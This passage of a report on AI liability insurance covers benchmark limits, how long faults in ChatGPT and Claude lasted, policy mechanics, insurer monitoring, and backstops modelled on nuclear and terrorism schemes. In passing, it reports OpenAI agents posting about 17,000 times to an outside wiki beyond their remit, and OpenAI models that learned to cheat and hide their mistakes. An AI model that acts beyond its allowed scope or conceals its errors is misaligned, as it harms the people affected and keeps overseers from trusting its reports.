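Insurers could instead use models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) summarises a critique of these tests by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. The critique came in June 2026, after Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, while an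 insurer needs to know how it fails. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Leading models score about 95% on one science test and 98% on one programming test, so the scores do little to distinguish good risks from bad ones. Current methods also do not measure whether failures would affect many policyholders at once.

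Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, argued that a model nobody can independently evaluate "cannot be meaningfully priced" (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). He probably exaggerates the effect of restricting access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the restricted model Mythos and found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the same cyber attack tests. Most of an insurer's clients could not have used Mythos anyway. Weak benchmarks are a more serious problem because they affect the models that clients do use.

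### How long three failures lasted

OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of changes that made their products worse. These accounts give some idea of how long a fault can last before the developer understands it, though the incidents were not insurance disasters.

| Product | Fault began | Developer's first signs of trouble | Last fix | Full explanation | Days from start to explanation |
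|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 24 April | By 27 April | About 29 April | 2 May | 8 |
| Claude, 2025 | 5 August | Incident opened in early September | By 12 September | 17 September | 43 |
| Claude Code and related tools, 2026 | 4 March | Early March | 20 April | 23 April | 50 |

The ChatGPT case is the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began restoring the old version on 28 April, four days after the rollout started, while Trout and colleagues report a week. It also describes the flattery as an unintended result of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

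OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. OpenAI expected the effects to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and an insurer would have had no warning that the risk had changed.

Anthropic took longer to understand the bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, dates the earliest bug to 5 August. It initially affected a small share of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, but spread from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Two other bugs overlapped with it and produced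 different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation for its delay in finding the bugs. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, including some they needed to find the bugs. An outside insurer would have had even less chance than these engineers of finding the cause.

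The 2026 case mainly concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
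- On 16 April it told the models to keep their answers short, which made their code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The bug from 26 March had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of testing.

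In all three cases, users' reactions revealed a problem that the developer's tests had missed. Users noticed that the tool was forgetful or the chatbot too flattering, but a fault whose mistakes look like good answers could last much longer. However, none of the three lasted nine months, and the 2026 changes did not affect companies that used Anthropic's models directly through its programming interface.

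### Finding the cause and counting the policyholders

When an accountant sends a client the wrong tax figure, an AI model may have made the mistake, or the accountant may have given a sound model the wrong data. The accountant is probably liable to the client either way. The difference matters to the insurer because a faulty model could be producing the same mistake at hundreds of other firms. Kenneally thinks AI's part in a loss is harder to establish than people realize, because AI is now embedded in so much other work.

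A shared fault can also be hard to see in the number of claims. Suppose one fault leads to 500 claims spread evenly across 40 insurers, so each receives 12 or 13. An insurer that normally gets 100 professional liability claims a year should expect that number to vary by about ten in either direction, so a dozen more would look like a slightly bad year. The insurers might have to compare their claims to discover the common cause, and this would work only if each had recorded which model its client used.

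The developer could often identify the affected customers much faster, but it may not tell insurers. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents posted to outside websites. An insurer relying on the company's announcements would not have known about the episode until then. Outside researchers had published their findings the day before, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

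### A fault found after one month or nine

Suppose a fault begins on 1 March 2027 in a model used by 500 insured deployers. Each deployer causes its customers $100,000 of harm a month, or $50m in total. The developer repairs the fault as soon as anyone discovers it, and the customers sue four months later. The harm comes to $50m if discovery takes one month and $450m, or $900,000 per deployer, if it takes nine.

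All the policies run from 1 January to 31 December. Their limits are high enough, there are no deductibles, and the claims-made policies have retroactive dates before the fault began. The insurer does not cancel any policy during its term.

| Who pays (illustrative) | Found on 1 April 2027 | Found on 1 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $50m | $450m |
| When customers sue | August 2027 | April 2028 |
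| Paid under occurrence policies | $50m | $450m |
| Paid under claims-made policies, if the insurer renews on the same terms | $50m | $450m |
| Paid under claims-made policies, if the insurer does not renew | $50m | $0 |

Under occurrence policies, the insurer owes the full amount in both cases because all the harm happened during 2027. Refusing to renew protects it only from later harm.

Under claims-made policies, an insurer that learns of the fault on 1 December has a month to decide whether to renew. If it refuses, the policies end before anyone has sued, and the free 60-day extension described earlier also runs out before April. Deployers may still be covered, because many claims-made policies let a policyholder report circumstances likely to lead to a claim, so that a later lawsuit counts under the current policy. But each deployer would have to learn in December that it uses the faulty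 model and report it in time.

A longer delay could help those deployers. If the fault came to light on 1 January 2028, just after the insurer had renewed all 500 policies, the harm would be $500m and the claims would arrive in May, during the new policy period. The insurer would owe the full $500m unless it could cancel the new policies or dispute the claims, whereas it would owe nothing if the fault came to light a month earlier.

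Early discovery is more useful to an insurer when the developer can't repair the fault immediately. Suppose the fault causes $50m of harm a month and takes three months to repair, and the insurer has sold occurrence policies that it can cancel with a month's notice. If the insurer learns of the fault after one month, it pays for two of the four months of harm, or $100m of $200m. If it learns after nine months, it pays for ten of the twelve, or $500m of $600m. Cancelling saves $100m either way, but that is half of the loss in the first case and a sixth in the second.

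### Whether late discovery keeps cover in force

These examples and the documented cases support one hopeful conclusion, that insurers can't withdraw before paying for a failure they can't see. OpenAI began to reverse its update within four days, so even the seven-day notices that airlines' insurers used in 2001 would have been too slow. Anthropic had fixed all three of Claude's 2025 bugs before it explained them publicly, so an insurer that cancelled after reading the explanation would have avoided none of the harm.

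Insurers would have a better chance to withdraw cover if the danger developed in public. A lawsuit that could make every deployer liable for its chatbot's promises may spend years in the courts. An insurer following the case could add an exclusion long before the final ruling, although it might still have to pay claims under occurrence policies it had already sold. Changes in the law are therefore the route to simultaneous claims that most resembles the recession credit insurers saw approaching in 2008.

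However, insurers may not be able to afford cover that survives because they are unaware of a loss. An insurer that expects any fault like the one in the example to last a month might hold $50m for it. If it can't rule out a fault lasting nine months, it needs $450m. At the 15% return on capital that Busse and colleagues use, the extra $400m costs $60m a year, or $120,000 for each of the 500 deployers. An insurer that didn't charge for the extra capital could run out of money when the claims arrived.

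In insurance, ambiguity means not knowing how likely or how large a loss is, whereas with ordinary risk the insurer knows the odds. Gallagher Re, quoted in Risk & Insurance, says that pricing such uncertainty "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both". This is a broker's judgment rather than a measurement, but the capital cost in the example shows why premiums would rise even if no fault ever occurred.

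A long delay also makes disputes more likely. The deployer may have changed its instructions several times since the fault began, or deleted the records that would show which version of the model gave a particular answer. With $450m at stake, the insurer would have a strong reason to argue that an excluded cause was responsible, or that some of the harm happened outside the policy period. US mortgage insurers likewise examined many loan files closely only after borrowers had defaulted.

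Once insurers find a failure, poor records could also lead them to withdraw cover from companies the failure didn't affect. If the insurer in the example has 2,500 clients and doesn't know which 500 use the faulty model, it can avoid further losses from the fault only by excluding AI for all of them. Good records would make a narrower exclusion possible, but insurers might still not choose it. Credit insurers knew exactly which buyers they covered and still cut limits for whole sectors.

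Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown that insurers worsened by suddenly withdrawing. This is a worst case, not a forecast, and the figure combines the effect of the withdrawal with the rest of the slowdown.

Late discovery helps preserve occurrence cover for harm that has already happened, but it is likely to make later cover scarcer and more expensive. Insurers that cannot see failures developing may also leave the market before one happens. Hinton cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 American states by mid-2026, though insurers may not apply them all. AI insurers seem less likely than credit insurers to cancel cover during a failure, and more likely to exclude the risk in advance or withdraw broadly after discovering a failure.

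### Whether logs and tests could make AI easier to monitor

AI could be easier to monitor than a buyer's finances. A retailer may hide a shortage of cash until its next accounts, and an insurer can't rerun the retailer's last six months to see what went wrong. A deployer can log every question and answer, and an insurer can give a model the same test questions every day.

Such testing could work very well for a fault that affects many kinds of answer. Suppose a system normally gets 2% of answers wrong and a fault raises this to 4%. An insurer that asks 1,000 test questions a day would expect about 20 wrong answers on a normal day, usually give or take four or five. With the fault it would expect about 40, so it would probably notice within a day. But if the fault affected only one question in a thousand and made that answer wrong every time, the expected number would rise from 20 to about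 21, which nobody would notice. The Claude Code bug of 26 March was narrow in this way, since it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour.

Testing a model can be inexpensive. One broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance. Running the set every week would cost about $260,000 a year, or $520 each if 500 deployers shared the bill. But this would test only the model, not the instructions, documents and checks that each deployer adds to it.

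AI may also help find faults that people miss. When Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code changes involved in the 2026 case, Opus 4.7 found the 26 March bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 found it only when given enough of the company's code to understand the context, and insurers don't have that access.

To monitor AI better than credit insurers monitor buyers, an insurer would need at least the following:

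- from each deployer, the model and version it uses, notice of changes to its system, and logs of questions and answers
- from the deployer's customers or its complaints records, evidence of what happened after they received the answers
- from the developer, notice of every change to a model, the results of its internal tests, and a list of the customers that a fault affected
- permission to repeat old questions on old versions of the model, to find out when a fault began

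Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model developers to track how policyholders use AI and to monitor their controls. They also suggest regular testing, and technical reports on the cause of a failure before an insurer settles a major claim. Insurers could make access to this information a condition of cover, as Euler Hermes did when it stopped insuring McCain's suppliers because McCain would not share its monthly accounts.

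Deployers may resist sharing their logs with insurers because the same logs could help customers sue them. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that critics have found cases of insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by hiding information. Insurers may also prefer that some records not exist because they would have to pay the damages. Privacy is another obstacle, since the logs may contain medical or financial details about people who never agreed to share them with an insurer.

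The logs also have to be trustworthy. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had learned to cheat and hide their mistakes, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026). An insurer would therefore need records of what an AI agent did, such as the payments it made, and could not rely on the agent's own summary.

Better monitoring would also give AI insurers more opportunity to withdraw. With full access, the insurer in the example might discover the fault after a week, when it had caused about $12m of harm. The insurer could then warn all 500 deployers to stop using the model, and those that did would prevent further losses. If its contracts allowed, it could also send them all cancellation notices the same day.

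## Arrangements that could keep AI cover in force

An insurer that has given up its right to cancel cannot send those notices. But its promise is worth little if it runs out of money, and companies whose old policies pay in full may still find that nobody will sell them new ones. An arrangement that keeps AI cover in force has to pass three tests:

- Does the promise bind the insurer while the failure unfolds?
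- Is the money there afterwards?
- Can companies buy new cover the next year?

### Longer policies and captives

Multi-year policies would mainly slow insurers' exit. Suppose every deployer has a one-year policy that ends on 31 December. After a serious failure in October, insurers could leave the whole market within three months. If deployers instead had non-cancellable three-year policies, with a third expiring each year, two-thirds would still have cover in the year after the failure and one-third in the year after that. Insurers could use the time to find out what went wrong, and some might return. The American liability crisis of 1985–86 eased within a few years.

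The policy limit would have to renew each year, because one large claim could otherwise use up all three years' cover. The insurer would also need reinsurance for the full three years. Reinsurers often commit for only one year, and at least one shipping club cancelled war cover in the Gulf in 2026 because its reinsurers had cancelled first. A longer policy term would not give the insurer more money to pay claims, as customers of the bond insurers learned after 2008.

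A developer's captive insurer would keep covering its parent, but it may be unable to pay if the failure also ruins the parent. Trout adds that a captive does little to restrain a developer that is racing its rivals for market share. He would not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive that insures only its parent.

### The layers of nuclear liability insurance

Trout and CSIS both look to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which sets out who pays the public after an accident at an American nuclear power station. Each site must carry $500m of liability insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158m per reactor, whichever reactor had the accident. These retrospective premiums, paid only after an accident, total about $15bn, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance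 and Disaster Relief*. Trout and colleagues give an older figure of about $13bn. With the site's own insurance and a possible 5% surcharge, the total can reach about $16.3bn.

Suppose an accident causes $5bn of damage. The insurers pay $500m, and reactor owners owe the other $4.5bn, about $47m per reactor. Owners pay at most $24.7m per reactor a year, so collecting the money takes about two years. Collecting the full $158m per reactor would take more than six. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out that the annual limit protects owners' finances but could delay payments to victims.

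The government's commitment is weaker than Trout and colleagues suggest when they describe it as the third layer. Above the limit, Congress has to decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not say where the money would come from. Damage could well exceed the limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, cost the public more than $90bn. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8bn.

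The system has a better record of staying in force. Once a reactor has this protection, it keeps it for as long as it operates, even if Congress lets the authority to protect new reactors expire. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs. The insurers' pool still sells the cover. But no accident's costs have exceeded the insurance layer, so nobody knows how reliably owners would pay their retrospective premiums.

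The Act also settles in advance who is liable. Reactor owners must accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. An AI version would need a similar rule, or developers, deployers and their insurers could spend years arguing over who should pay first.

### A mutual owned by AI developers

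Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, to insure each other against catastrophes. It would have no outside shareholders pressing it to leave the market after a bad year, and its members would have good reason to watch one another and share the cost of safety research.

Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of nuclear operators. The comparison is imperfect because, according to the NRC, that company insures damage and clean-up at the reactor site. A separate pool of ordinary insurers covers claims from the public. The retrospective premium is the closer precedent for developers that promise to pay one another's victims.

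A serious weakness of a developers' mutual is that the failure that creates the claims may also cut every member's income and market value. Trout and colleagues say that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt all the leading developers, and they expect this shared danger to make members police each other. Such an accident could also leave all the members short of money when the mutual needs it.

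Suppose five developers each promise to pay $4bn after a catastrophe, for a total of $20bn. One of them causes $20bn of harm and goes bankrupt. If its customers move to the other four, those four may earn more and can pay $16bn. If customers and investors lose confidence in AI altogether, and each surviving developer can raise only $1bn, the victims get $4bn.

Nuclear operators are in a stronger position. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315m a year, so the most it could owe in one year is about 8% of its sales. People still need electricity after an accident somewhere else, although a government might shut other reactors, as Japan did after Fukushima. Losing one reactor also removes only about 1% of the payers, compared with 20% in a mutual of five developers.

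The best reply is to collect the money beforehand. If each of the five developers paid $400m a year into a fund, it would hold $20bn after ten years, before interest. $400m is less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its sales pace in the third quarter of 2026. The fund would have to hold assets such as short-term government bonds, because shares could fall in the same crisis. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on America's main share index since ChatGPT appeared.

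Paying in advance makes the money much safer, but the fund would have only $2bn after its first year and would need reinsurance or a state guarantee until it grew. A catastrophe could also empty the fund, and its weakened members would have to refill it before they could insure one another again. Membership would have to be compulsory, because a developer could otherwise leave when it expected to pay for a rival's mistakes.

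### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster, and a trust holds the money. The investors receive more interest than they would on an ordinary bond. If a disaster that meets the bond's terms happens before the bond matures, the insurer can use some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back.

Investors cannot withdraw when a loss looks likely, and the money is already in the trust, so this arrangement does very well on the first two tests. It does worse on the third because, after a payout, the insurer must find new investors, who may want a much higher return or refuse to invest. Bonds like these are also expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

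AI liability would be an awkward fit for a catastrophe bond. Suppose a $500m bond pays out if one model's failure causes more than $5bn of insured losses within a year. If the losses reach $4.6bn, or $8bn spread over three years of lawsuits, the insurer gets nothing. The payout could instead depend on the insurer's own losses, but investors would then have to rely on it to choose its customers carefully and settle claims honestly. The trust holding investors' money might also have to keep it for years after the bond matured, while courts worked out what the insurer owed.

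Trout and colleagues doubt that the price of such a bond would, as some people hope, reveal how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Their reason is that developers know far more about their models than investors do.

### The terrorism programme

After insurers excluded terrorism in 2001 and 2002, Congress made them offer it to businesses again and agreed to share the losses. Businesses don't have to buy the cover, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). The programme works as follows:

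1. The Treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5m of insured losses.
2. Federal payments become available if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200m in a year.
3. Each insurer pays its own losses up to 20% of the previous year's premiums from the kinds of insurance in the programme.
4. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until total insured losses reach $100bn in a year.

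An insurer with $1bn of these premiums and $1.2bn of losses would pay the first $200m and a fifth of the remaining $1bn, or $400m in all. The Treasury would pay the other $800m. The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance but can recover money later through surcharges on commercial policies. The programme has never paid a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026).

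The TRIA programme's weak point is that it expires. When it briefly lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically and removed cover without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (Office of Senator Crapo). The current programme ends in December 2027. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the House and Senate each approved a seven-year extension in 2026 but disagreed on thresholds. Newsroom America listed another House vote for 8 December. An insurance trade official told Carrier Management (2026) that insurers were already writing policies to allow for a lapse.

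An AI programme with an expiry date could fail in the same way, since insurers already have many approved AI exclusions ready to use. The existing programme would not help with most AI failures, because it can cover a cyber attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism but not a developer's faulty update.

| Arrangement | Binding through the failure? | Money there afterwards? | New cover the next year? | Status |
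|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable multi-year policy | Yes, until it expires | If the insurer holds enough capital | Not guaranteed after expiry | A product in trade credit; AI insurers rarely publish their terms |
| Captive | Yes | If the parent or reinsurers can pay | If the parent survives | Product |
| Developers' mutual that collects after a loss | If members cannot leave | Doubtful if all members suffer | Doubtful | Proposal |
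| Developers' mutual with a prepaid fund | Yes | Up to the size of the fund | If members refill it | Proposal |
| Catastrophe bond | Yes, until it matures | Yes, if the loss meets its terms | If investors return | A product for cyber; a proposal for AI |
| Nuclear liability system | Yes | About $16bn, over several years | Yes, so far | Law |
| Terrorism programme | Until December 2027, unless extended | A federal share of losses up to $100bn a year | Insurers must offer it | Law |

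### Two plans for AI

In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues predict that companies could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. For catastrophes, they propose combining a mutual, catastrophe bonds and a state backstop. They also discuss making the rest of the industry pay victims if the developer at fault goes bankrupt. In return for the backstop, the government could charge premiums and require better security. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models. The lead author works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market.

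Gregory Allen's September 2026 report for CSIS makes four recommendations, starting with a database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency. One part would collect voluntary, anonymous reports, as NASA does for near misses in aviation. The other would hold mandatory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Making those reports mandatory would probably require a new law. Trout and colleagues also want a shared database and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. To help an insurer find a fault that affects many of its clients, the reports would have to identify the model and version, even if they hid the company's name.

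Allen also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and to identify the gaps in cover they leave. W. R. Berkley's wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a lawsuit merely mentioned AI. He would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber losses. This would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but companies would learn about them before they had a claim.

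Allen's third recommendation is a federal backstop modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers and insurers would pay roughly the first $500m of losses, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay last. Allen would prepare the backstop now but wait for incident data before setting its terms. The risk is that it would then come too late, as Britain's 2009 top-up scheme did when it opened after most of the cuts in cover. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a law with provisional thresholds and adjusting them later.

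The fourth arrangement is to license independent organisations that check AI systems against set standards. An insurer that trusted their work might keep covering verified companies after a failure instead of dropping the whole sector. But a check on how a deployer uses a model may not reveal a defect in the model itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Allen replies that governments would license the verifiers and that state bills would bar the verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a verifier would still depend on its clients for repeat business. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored Allen's report.

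Parts of both plans already exist. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027, and their verification will carry some weight in a system's favor as evidence in court. The audits that AIUC already requires are a private version of this verification. A broader Ohio bill was still in committee in August, and a federal system of licensed verifiers exists only as a discussion draft. The national incident database and the AI backstop are still proposals.

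Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom Allen cites, think worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary claims. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and it still excludes or limits cover for many catastrophes.

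### What would trigger a backstop

An AI failure may have no location and no clear start, so it could be harder to define for a government backstop than a nuclear accident, which happens at a known site, or a terrorist attack, which a named official certifies. Governments have already struggled with this problem in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, report that insurers have asked for a federal cyber backstop at various times, but it was never clear which losses the government would regard as catastrophic.

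Allen proposes writing into law what kind of model failure counts, the total losses required, and who certifies them. He points to Merck's $1.4bn dispute with its insurers, which lasted until 2024, over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya attack.

His definition would work best for a faulty update from one developer. It might not include a jailbreak that affects several companies' models, or harm from agents that each work as intended. A court ruling that makes thousands of deployers liable involves no model failure.

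The government could avoid some of these disputes by sharing an insurer's total AI losses, so that nobody would have to prove the claims shared a cause. Britain's 2020 scheme did this for trade credit. If the state paid 80% of AI claims above twice an insurer's yearly premiums, an insurer with $300m of premiums and $1.2bn of claims would pay $720m, and the state would pay $480m. The insurer and the state could still disagree about what counts as an AI claim. The state would also pay for some careless underwriting, though the insurer's $720m share would give it a good reason to be careful.

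### Whether a backstop weakens care

Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. They prefer the nuclear system because private companies pay first and because it has earned the government a modest net income.

That income doesn't show that the government charged enough, because a guarantee against a very rare disaster makes money in almost every year, even if its price is far too low. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act also argue that its limit on liability is a subsidy, because it spares reactor owners the full cost of the worst accidents.

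A stronger argument, from Trout and colleagues, is that a government can't credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe. Developers may therefore already expect a rescue, without having paid for it or accepted any conditions. A formal backstop could reduce moral hazard if it charged for that help and enforced strict safety requirements. But if the government gave in on price or conditions, the backstop would make matters worse.

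### Whether insurance makes companies safer

American officials hoped in 2012 that cyber insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could not show whether a company had set up its protections properly. Most based their prices on revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower a company's premium. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they add that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept details of security failures out of the record because victims might use them in court. They expect similar problems with AI and would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests.

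Trout's December 2025 paper finds that whether insurance reduces harm depends on what it covers. Studies found that insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm, while cover for frequent, minor pollution had little benefit or made companies less careful. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. The nuclear insurers' pool employs engineers who inspect reactors, and its safety ratings agree fairly well with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports. This suggests that the engineers can recognise a safer plant. It doesn't show that their inspections made plants safer, because the commission also supervises reactors closely.

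Trout proposes compulsory insurance only for the few frontier AI developers, with limits of about $2bn or more and no exclusions for the worst catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and hardly any to offer much more than $500m. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the state would require insurers to share the risk.

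The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A specialist insurer with a handful of large developers could afford to employ engineers to inspect each one, as the nuclear pool does. An insurer with thousands of deployers would probably send questionnaires, as cyber insurers do. Trout also accepts that insurers may be unable to price differences in safety between developers accurately, but he thinks even crude premiums could discourage developers from releasing products too quickly.

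Cyber insurance has also survived without doing much to improve security. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers' claims were 32.4% of their premiums, partly because policies had strict limits and exclusions. AI insurers could likewise stay in business by charging enough and refusing to cover the worst losses. If a state backstop paid for those losses while insurers did little to prevent them, cover would stay in force, but taxpayers would bear much of the risk.
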